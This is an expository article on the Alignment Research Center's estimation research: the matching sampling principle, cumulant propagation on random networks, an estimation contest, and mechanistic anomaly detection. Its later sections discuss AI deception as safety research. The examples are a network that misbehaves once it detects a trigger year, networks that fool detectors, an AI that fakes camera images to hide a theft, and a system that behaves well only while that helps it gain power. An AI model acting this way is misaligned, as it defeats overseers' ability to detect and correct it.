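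In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the people who supply arguments choose the predictors, because each argument includes calculations that the estimator must take into account. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with work by Boaz Barak, who looks for estimates that seem reasonable to a large class of observers fixed in advance. Kosoy includes every efficient predictor, so no one has to choose among them. One version of Kosoy's optimality condition requires the estimator's errors to be almost uncorrelated with the output of any polynomial-time algorithm, which amounts to approximate multiaccuracy for all such algorithms. This standard is much stronger, and general proofs that an estimator meets it rely on advice or on a search through all short programs.

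Judging a heuristic estimator by its average error requires choosing a distribution over expressions. PAC learning avoids this choice because the sample comes from whatever distribution the learner will face, but a heuristic estimator has no such sample. If the estimator had to be 1-accurate for every distribution, meaning that its average error is always zero, it would have to calculate every expression exactly. This is because some distributions always produce the same expression, and the average error on those is zero only if the estimate for that expression is exactly right.

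Someone has to choose the distribution, and Christiano and colleagues consider this perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy, because the choice seems arbitrary. They want estimates that depend only on what the arguments establish, and regard a background distribution as a "crutch". ARC reports that these difficulties led it to reject accuracy as a formalization of the principle of unpredictable errors. Christiano and colleagues still believe that a good heuristic estimator, if there is one, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they have no version to propose that they find satisfactory.

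## The proposal that estimators should match random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) next criterion compares a heuristic estimator with random sampling, which runs a computation on random inputs and averages the outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces the matching sampling principle (MSP), the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling in the same running time. "Mechanistic", which still has no formal definition, is ARC's newer word for the estimates that Christiano and colleagues called deductive, which are made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Before the MSP, ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. ARC mainly wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic, which may happen too rarely for sampling to detect.

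### The error of a sample average

Suppose a network's output on a random input has variance σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the outputs from N independent runs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the sample average has variance σ²/N. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the network's mean output, so σ²/N is also its expected squared error. With N = 1/ε² runs, this error is ε²σ².

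For example, a network that outputs 1 on 30% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has an expected squared error of 0.000021, so its estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point. The formula does not depend on the network's size or the number of possible inputs, which makes sampling hard to improve on.

### The first version and its flaw

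ARC's first statement of the principle is about functions with random bits as inputs. An architecture M is the layout of a network, and its parameters θ are the numbers that fill in the layout. For every architecture there should be an estimator G such that, for every choice of parameters, there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of θ in length, with which G satisfies three conditions for every ε above 0:

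1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. G is mechanistic.

The designer of G knows the architecture but not the parameters. The explanation comes after the parameters are fixed, so it can describe that particular network. ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and opaque as the network itself.

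If a network always outputs 1, the variance is zero, so the second condition requires G to return exactly 1, even if it only has time for a single run. Sampling would get this right after one run by assuming that the other inputs behave the same way. G cannot assume that, so it needs an explanation of why the output is always 1, and ARC believes that a short one exists. Without the third condition the principle would be trivial, since sampling meets the first two on average.

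This version has a flaw, which ARC points out. The explanation can simply state the network's average output, and G can copy it.

ARC's solution is to ask many questions about the same network. The input now has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and G must estimate the average output over random x for a given c. For example, c might be a position in a board game and x the dice rolls that follow. Whoever supplies the explanation must do so before anyone draws c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list. (With ten bits there are only 1,024, and the explanation for a large network could still list them all, so the solution depends on long contexts.) The second condition becomes

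average over c of (G's estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x.

G may therefore do worse than sampling on some contexts if it does better on others. This is the version that ARC endorses.

The principle applies even when the architecture is a universal computer that treats its parameters as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. An estimator for this computer would also work for any network that runs within the time limit, because the network can be rewritten as a program only a constant longer than its parameters. The principle therefore implies that a single estimator could handle every program within the limit, given a good explanation of each, which is a much stronger claim than one about neural networks alone.

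### Explanations that someone can find

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, and returns the parameters. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs in at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and returns an explanation. The error condition in this version averages over seeds as well as contexts.

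Because E has the seed, it can follow the training run step by step and build the explanation as the network changes. If E takes as long as T, it doubles the computation needed for training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can search for the worst possible parameters and E can search for the most helpful explanation.

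Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a reason for watching training instead of studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its output on each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the weights alone could find the network's structure, but an observer of the training run could record that structure as it appeared.

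G need not be able to check the explanation. Suppose T tries many random sets of parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. E can observe this but has no short proof to give G, so G must accept the explanation without checking it. ARC thinks that requiring checkable explanations would multiply the allowed running time by the number of parameters, perhaps a million or more. The 2022 test for heuristic estimators required an estimate to withstand misleading arguments. The newer principle drops that requirement and relies on whoever supplies the explanation.

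### Reasons for believing it

ARC supports the principle with an informal argument about a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Presuming independence at every gate gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. With 10,000 random inputs, a sample average is typically off by 0.005, so sampling can detect the 0.01 difference. ARC describes two ways a mechanistic estimator could detect it too.

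Several gates might use the same input, as both AND gates used s in the three-input circuit. The explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits. These have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit might output 1 on 502 of them, or 49%. If 1,024 coin flips had decided the outputs, the share of 1s would typically be within 1.6 percentage points of 50%, so the 49% needs no explanation beyond chance. The explanation only has to show that the other 90 bits don't affect the output. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer.

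With a budget of only 512 runs, the estimator can check 512 settings and assume that half of the rest output 1. If the outputs are like coin flips, its expected squared error is 512 × 0.25/1,024², or about 0.00012. Sampling with 512 runs has an expected squared error of 0.25/512, or about 0.00049. The estimator's error is only four times smaller, which matters little because the principle ignores constant factors. Cases like this are why ARC conjectures only that estimators can match sampling. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

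In ARC's example of a large gain, a detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. According to ARC, someone who knows the conditions are independent could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total. That is optimistic, because a million runs will miss a one-in-a-million event about 37% of the time. Estimating each probability to within about 10% takes about 300 million runs in total, which is still over 3 billion times fewer than 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of an alarm would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

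Matching sampling is a weak requirement for events this rare. With 10,000 runs, sampling will almost always find no alarms and return 0, but on rare occasions it will find one and return 1/10,000, so its expected squared error is about 10⁻²². Always returning 0 gives a squared error of only 10⁻³⁶. In general, returning 0 has a lower expected squared error than N runs of sampling whenever the probability is below about 1/N. So an estimator can match sampling at every feasible number of runs and still provide no information about the events ARC cares about most. ARC's plans depend on the hope that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will be much more accurate than sampling on those events.

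The circuit argument also assumes much of what it is meant to support. It divides any surprising average into structure, which an explanation can describe, and chance, which the estimator can check directly. ARC concludes that if an estimator does worse than sampling, its explanation must have been incomplete. This assumes that a complete explanation of the permitted length always exists. It also makes the principle impossible to refute with a failed attempt, since someone might still find a better explanation.

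### Random half-spaces and other products

The first problem ARC tackled with this approach has no trained parameters, so it needs no explanation. The problem is to estimate, given k random directions in n dimensions, the probability that another random direction x is within 90 degrees of all of them. Each of the k directions defines a half-space, so this is the probability that x lies in all k half-spaces. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ.

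When two directions are 60 degrees apart, their half-spaces overlap in a wedge of 120 degrees out of 360, so the probability that x lies in both is 1/3, not the 1/4 that independence would give. A simple approximation recovers most of the difference. Suppose x has independent standard normal coordinates, and z₁ and z₂ are its inner products with the two directions. For each z, the best straight-line approximation to the rule "1 if z is at least 0, otherwise 0" is 0.5 + 0.399z. The average of z₁z₂ is the cosine of the angle between the directions, 0.5, so multiplying the two approximations and averaging gives 0.25 + 0.159 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

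ARC's algorithm extends this idea. It goes through the half-spaces one at a time, multiplies its current approximation by the next rule, and replaces the product with the best polynomial of degree d. Finally, it returns the exact average of the last polynomial. The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 runs allows degree 2, and a million runs allow degree 3. Running the algorithm in the time sampling would take was hard, and ARC managed it by writing the polynomials in a different basis. The comparison with sampling averages over random sets of directions. ARC has no general method for directions drawn from other normal distributions or chosen by a learning algorithm.

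Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies the method to other problems in which the output is a product of many random factors, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula made of three-condition clauses and estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. At each step the algorithm has to select which parts of the running product to keep. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, it can keep the parts that are likely to affect the final average most.

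For half-spaces and random formulas, ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. For permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s, its methods are further behind. In 2025 ARC listed permanents of random matrices of +1s and −1s as a solved case, but it now calls them trivial. The terms of such a permanent are uncorrelated and average to zero, so one can calculate some of them and count the rest as zero. ARC has released these results as working notes, not as a paper.

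### Random networks

The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights, then applies an activation function to each result. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over random inputs. The weights and inputs both come from normal distributions. The weights take the place of the context c, so the error condition averages over networks.

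The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Without running the network, it summarizes the distribution of the numbers in one layer, uses that summary to calculate the next layer's, and gets the average output from the last one. The summaries consist of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The user chooses the highest order to track, K.

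For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables. A neuron in the next layer receives ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), which has mean 0 and variance 0.68, and applies ReLU again. With K = 2, the calculation treats the difference as normal and gives an average output of 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time and so is not normal. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms instead of two, so the total is much closer to normal and low-order cumulants are enough.

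The calculation has to handle a neuron paired with itself separately. The formula for the covariance of two neurons after an activation function is an infinite series in powers of their covariance before the function. For two different neurons in a random network of width 256, that covariance is around 1/√256 = 1/16, so later terms shrink quickly and the algorithm can drop them. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, so dropping terms causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and a related adjustment from the algorithm, its error stopped falling with width.

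They prove two theorems, which hold for any fixed depth as the width n grows:

- If ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, cumulant propagation matches sampling up to a constant factor. Its average squared error is of order ε², and its running time is of order n²/ε², which is what 1/ε² runs of the network take.
- If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², an improved version needs time only of order n/ε², so it is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

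The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe the results extend to other activation functions with more work. They could not analyse exactly how the constant factors depend on depth.

The tests were on ReLU networks of width 256, and used 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) to calculate the averages that the estimates should match. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithm had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling in practice, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

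Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by replacing the last activation function with a rule that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3. With 4 hidden layers and K = 3, the algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was under 30% of the true probability for events with a probability of around 2 in a million, which is about a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695. For such events, sampling with the same number of operations does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm remained more accurate than sampling and the other methods they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

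### Deeper networks and the estimation contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the company AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed number of operations. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC concedes that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

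Phase 1 opened in June with networks of width 256 and 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, 16 layers) so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026.

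Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. L/n is 1/8 for the Phase 1 networks and 1/64 for the Phase 2 networks, so with K = 3 the error limit would be 512 times smaller in Phase 2. The 4-layer networks of width 256 on which the algorithm beat sampling also have a ratio of 1/64. If the conjecture holds, mechanistic methods should have a much better chance of beating sampling in Phase 2, though the advantage would come from the choice of networks.

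More detailed accounts of Phase 1 are unofficial. The contestant jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311, compared analytic methods with sampling over a range of widths and depths in *predicting a network without running* (2026). The depth at which sampling overtook the analytic methods rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 dimensions the two were almost equal. The leading entries beat plain sampling by spreading their inputs as evenly as possible over all directions and skipping neurons that rarely affect the output.

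The same contestant's LLM-assisted survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), describes one mechanistic entry that builds on cumulant propagation. On 30 test networks, it had about half the error of the K = 4 algorithm from Wu and colleagues and used roughly 1/200 of the compute. Its error was about eight times that of evenly spread sampling, but it used only about 0.5 billion counted operations, while leading sampling entries used well over 100 billion. AIcrowd gives no extra credit for using less than half the budget, so the ranking mostly reflects accuracy at large budgets, whereas the principle covers all budgets.

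The principle is that a good mechanistic estimator exists, whether or not anyone has found it, so the Phase 1 results do not refute it. They do show that the theorems, which let the width grow while the depth stays fixed, are a poor guide to networks of width 256 and depth 32. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

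### Trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation relies on low-order cumulants being the important ones. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the algorithm would need an explanation that identifies which ones to track.

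In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Its approach approximates the network's output before the final activation function by a high-degree polynomial. The explanation supplies the polynomial's coefficients, which fit in it as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn the coefficients during training. The estimator must then compute an infinite sum built from these coefficients to get the average output. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For merely large hidden layers, ARC was still looking for an efficient method.

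In its more recent account, ARC admits that there is not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, so that methods for random networks would apply. ARC does not think this works exactly as stated.

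The more ambitious conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match *any* estimation procedure, assumes that the estimator has access to the process that produced the parameters. Wu and colleagues point out that it would imply we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play. Nobody has done this for any network of practical interest.

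### Comparison with PAC learning

Like PAC learning, the matching sampling principle is a relativized success criterion, but it holds different things fixed. The table compares the agnostic version of PAC learning with ARC's main version of the principle.

| | PAC learning | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A hypothesis class chosen by the user | All parameter settings of an architecture |
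| Distribution | Any fixed distribution, unknown to the learner | Uniformly random contexts and inputs, known to the estimator |
| Budget | A number of examples that depends on ε and δ; in Valiant's version, also polynomial time | The time for 1/ε² runs, up to a constant factor |
| Outside help | None | An explanation about as long as the parameters |
| Benchmark | The best rule in the class | The average of 1/ε² random runs |
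| Allowed error | At most ε above the benchmark, except on a fraction δ of samples | Average squared error at most ε² times the average variance |
| Order of choices | Learner and sample size, then the distribution | Estimator, then parameters, then explanation, then ε |
| When it is possible | Exactly when the VC dimension is finite | Conjectured to be always possible |

Unlike PAC learning, ARC's principle does not need a restricted class. However awkward the parameters are, the explanation can depend on them and describe exactly what makes them awkward. The principle does not specify how to find that explanation, so the train-and-explain version is a closer counterpart to Valiant's requirement that the learner be efficient.

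Random sampling is also an easier benchmark to check against than PAC learning's, which is the best rule in the class. Nobody using PAC learning knows in advance how good that rule is, but the expected error of sampling is easy to calculate, and anyone who can run the network can compare an estimator with it.

ARC disliked accuracy as a criterion because someone had to choose a distribution of expressions. The new criterion reduces that problem for a network with a natural distribution of inputs, since the network's average output is already defined over that distribution. Some of the problem remains, because in the random-network results the weights are the context. The guarantee there covers average error over a population of networks, and a trained network is not a typical member of that population.

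The principle only partly has the five features that made the PAC definition productive. It is precise about time and error but not about the word "mechanistic", and only that word excludes sampling, which meets the other two conditions. Read literally, even the first theorem of Wu and colleagues is true of sampling, and it is interesting only because their algorithm isn't sampling. The second theorem doesn't have this problem, because an algorithm n times faster is an achievement however "mechanistic" is defined.

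Useful methods meet the criterion for random half-spaces and wide random networks, but none is known to do so for a network trained in the ordinary way. The criterion works well for ranking methods, which made the contest possible. Two estimators with the same budget can run on the same networks, and the one with the smaller error is better.

It is not yet possible to prove that no mechanistic estimator can match sampling on some architecture. Such a proof would have to rule out every mechanistic estimator, and without a definition of "mechanistic" it is unclear which algorithms those are.

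At a realistic width of 256, the measured advantage of 10 to 1,000 times is large enough to matter, and it does not depend on the hidden constants in the theorems. But the networks are shallow and untrained. Also, for the rare events that motivate the work, an estimator given any feasible amount of computation could satisfy the principle by returning zero.

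## What a relativized criterion for estimators would leave out

The matching sampling principle limits an estimator's running time and its average error. A method could meet both limits without providing the information people wanted about a network. How much that matters depends on how they plan to use the estimate.

### How often a network fails and why it succeeds

Some researchers mainly want to know how often a network fails. Developers usually make a network safer by finding inputs on which it misbehaves and training it on those. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, propose instead estimating the total probability of such inputs, including those nobody has found. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a network that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers could then train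 the network to lower the estimated failure rate. For this purpose it doesn't matter how the estimator arrives at its number, just as the PAC guarantee doesn't depend on how a learner found its rule.

Someone who cares only about accuracy should use the most accurate method, which so far has not been ARC's. ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* tests two kinds of method on small language models: importance sampling and extrapolation from a model's internal activity. Importance sampling runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more common, then corrects for that choice. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, points out in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that the extrapolation method inspired by the presumption of independence did worse than importance sampling.

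Others think the reason behind a result matters as much as its frequency. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will see. The cameras will show the diamond if nobody takes it, or if a thief takes it and feeds them a false picture. If a plan to protect the diamond and a plan to steal it and fake the picture would each work 99.9% of the time, an estimator can be exactly right about how often the diamond appears on camera and give the same number for both, even though the owner wants to know which plan it is.

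Defenders of accuracy can reply that we should estimate how often thefts happen, not how often the picture looks right. That requires a detector that recognises a theft even when the cameras show nothing wrong. ARC expects a network smarter than the detector to find ways of fooling it, so its plan uses two alarms, one for outputs that look catastrophic and one for outputs that look fine for an unusual reason. Training would make both alarms rare. Whether accurate frequency estimates are enough therefore depends on whether someone can build a detector that even networks trained to deceive it cannot fool.

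### What "mechanistic" rules out

Neither position gives a way to distinguish an explanation from a lucky or well-chosen sample. The matching sampling principle relies only on the undefined word "mechanistic" to make this distinction, because random sampling already meets its conditions on time and error.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example of what the word "mechanistic" is supposed to exclude. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it has no information about the network's structure that connects those 100 inputs to the rest. With 20 bits, that is about 0.0001. In Hume's example, this is like eating 100 loaves of bread that nourish you and having no expectation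 that the next one will. The estimator may return 1 only if it is given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mike's-Eye View*, Mike Winer states the usual informal definition as a rule against assuming that behaviour you have not seen looks like behaviour you have seen, "for any object". This covers more than the network's final output. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, one may not assume that they are correlated in general. Nor may one build a complicated object out of the network, run it on 100 inputs and trust the average.

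Winer also associates the word with a weaker property, breaking a network into pieces that cannot conspire. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but many neurons together may not be, so the pieces have to be both simple and unrelated to one another.

His main example comes from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats, so λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen numbers give 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the values are evenly split and unrelated to each other, so the calculated values give no information about the rest. It therefore counts each uncalculated value as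 zero and divides 40 by 2³⁰. The table adds a function that always returns +1.

| Function | True average | Sum ÷ 1,000 | Sum ÷ 2³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liouville function | Very close to 0 | 0.04 | 0.00000004 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0000009 |

If the values behave like coin flips, the average over all 2³⁰ of them is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while an average of 1,000 random values is typically off by about 0.03. A mechanistic estimate of zero is then around a thousand times more accurate than sampling. For the constant function, the mechanistic estimate is wrong by almost the largest amount possible until someone supplies the argument that the function is constant. Winer admits that such an estimator can perform terribly. Mathematicians have proved that the Liouville function is evenly split in the long run, but not that its values are unrelated.

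The example also shows that using random numbers doesn't make a method inductive. Both estimators can choose the same 1,000 numbers at random and do the same calculations, except for what they divide by.

But it isn't obvious that one of them is deductive and the other is not. Dividing by 2³⁰ is correct if every sequence of +1s and −1s is equally likely. Dividing by 1,000 is almost exactly correct if every *proportion* of +1s is equally likely, as Laplace assumed for his urn. Both apply pure mathematics to an assumption about the values nobody has calculated. So the prohibition bans one kind of assumption, and a formal definition would have to specify which assumptions are still allowed. It can't ban them all, because cumulant propagation assumes that high-order cumulants are negligible.

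ARC responds that its researchers have firm opinions about which methods count as mechanistic, so the principle is "formal enough to guide our research". That seems right for inventing methods, since nobody disputes that cumulant propagation is mechanistic and sampling isn't. It is less helpful to outsiders who have to judge a borderline method. A definition that sorted the clear cases correctly and also covered Laplace's estimator would solve this problem. Alternatively, if a method beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, one could in practice require that margin instead of requiring that a method be mechanistic.

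### Random networks and the one in use

The theorems about random networks bound the squared error averaged over many networks. If that average is one in a million, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above one in ten thousand. But the networks people use come from training, which may produce one from that 1%, or one so unusual that it has no effect on the average. The player who never rolled a six had the same problem with a 99% guarantee.

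ARC replies with the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when a network behaves in a way that a simple heuristic argument makes very unlikely, there is a structural reason, and giving the estimator that reason will correct the estimate. A counting argument gives the principle some support. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings of the weights has a certain property. One could list those settings in order and identify a network by its position in the list, which takes 1,000 fewer bits than writing out the weights. So any sufficiently rare property of a network gives it a shorter description. But producing the list might take longer than the age of the universe, and an estimator needs a description it can use quickly.

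ARC has sketched an approach based on compression, which treats a network's parameters as a program:

1. Find an estimator that works, without any explanation, for every program that has no much shorter program able to reconstruct it quickly.
2. For any other program, let the explanation be the shorter version. The estimator checks that it reconstructs the original, then analyses the shorter version instead.

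ARC does not know whether a second process could find the shorter version as fast as training finds the network. Winer illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, which learned board games without training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully describe the network, but using that description means repeating the training. He suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

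In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) doubts the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but the ARC team could not find a simple argument for it. The principle implies that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation. Matolcsi considers this an awkward belief to build a research programme on. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan works at about zero, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

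ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is a version of the principle for computations. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes wide random networks as a test case. When the activation function averages to zero, such a network's outputs are nearly independent, so a striking pattern in them would be surprising and need an explanation.

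Matolcsi wrote before ARC announced the matching sampling principle. In a 2026 comment on his post, a researcher who had returned to ARC called the newer claims bolder and easier to falsify. For example, the researcher said, given a chess-playing network and an opponent, ARC's method should be able to calculate how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Doing that for one network trained in the ordinary way would answer most of the objection about averages. A surprising property that provably had no short explanation would refute the principle.

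### Inputs known only from examples

Nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot the way they can write down the rules of chess. Winer accepts that analyzing a network won't reveal how often people want homework help rather than relationship advice, and that someone has to collect examples and generalize from them. This brings back induction and the assumption that future users will resemble past ones.

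He defends the exception by contrasting networks with nature. Training has heavily adjusted a network's parameters to make its behaviour look good to people, and possibly to fool them. The inputs that come from the world have not been adjusted in that way, unless somebody has tampered with the data. So he thinks people can safely learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they analyse the network mechanistically.

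This combination can also be more efficient than sampling. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. One uses T examples to estimate the mean and then calculates the network's average output for that distribution. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the "network" outputs 1 when its input is above 3, which happens about 0.135% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Averaging its outputs on the T examples gives an expected squared error of about 0.00135/T. Estimating the mean first gives about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times less. With 100 examples, the sample will usually contain no inputs above 3, while the other method's error is typically within about a third of the true probability.

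The gain comes from assuming a normal distribution. If extreme inputs are more common than they would be under that distribution, the estimate will be too low, and the error may not show up in 100 examples. As with the hypothesis class in PAC learning, someone has to choose the family of distributions on grounds that the method does not supply.

Matolcsi gives a case in which the missing information is a correlation. Suppose analysis shows that a network behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on how people write prompts, and studying the network cannot reveal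 this unless the network has learned it.

ARC holds that an estimate need only be as good as the network's own knowledge. A network that plans to misbehave when it sees a certain signal must be able to recognise the signal, so whatever it knows about how often the signal occurs should be somewhere in its weights. Matolcsi calls this reasonable but says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what "knows" means here. He also says the standard would not help predict ordinary misbehaviour, because a network probably doesn't know how often some odd prompt will make it misbehave.

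His broader worry is about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and there is nothing more in the network to explain. But one could say the same of "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and that explanation would miss any deception behind the behavior. He saw no principled way to decide which regularities can be accepted without further explanation. He also didn't see how to keep the search for explanations from being wasteful. A network might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and a search for good explanations could use all its resources rediscovering gravity.

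According to the same 2026 comment, ARC once expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen's being worth nine pawns, as brute regularities, but no longer does. It now requires an explanation for everything in a purely computational system and allows regularities only in facts about the data. It prefers simple regularities such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes very few parameters to store, to ones such as "this model is always nice", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The commenter also thinks that details without structure no longer need explaining, because the estimator can deal with them by running for longer. Which facts about the data to learn remains an open question.

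This makes the distinction clearer than Matolcsi found it, but only in theory. One test would be to train a network on real text, let an estimator learn about the text from a limited sample, and compare the estimator's predictions for fresh text with those from running the network on the same sample. ARC intends to try purely computational settings first, such as networks that work inside a Python interpreter, and expects that if its approach fails at all, it will probably fail there too.

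### Whether one output arose for the usual reason

The owner of the diamond wants to know whether it stayed put on one particular evening. A low average error does not establish this, for the same reason that the PAC guarantee does not certify a particular rule. ARC proposes using mechanistic anomaly detection. Someone first collects many cases in which the diamond certainly stayed put and builds an explanation of why the cameras showed it. For each new case, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the picture and raises an alarm if it does not.

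In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would define such anomalies mathematically. It hasn't done so yet. Winer reports that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining average behaviour. *MAD Agenda*, written by someone outside ARC, proposes several conjectures, but a conjecture that the field agreed on would still have to define "the usual reason".

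In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi argues that this may be impossible. Suppose no example involved nanobots, and a robber then sends a swarm of them. The AI system builds its own swarm, shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but hardly for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill would set off the alarm, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases. A definition loose enough to accept the nanobots would also accept a theft by a system that behaves well only while that helps it gain power, because the system acts for the same reason when it steals the diamond.

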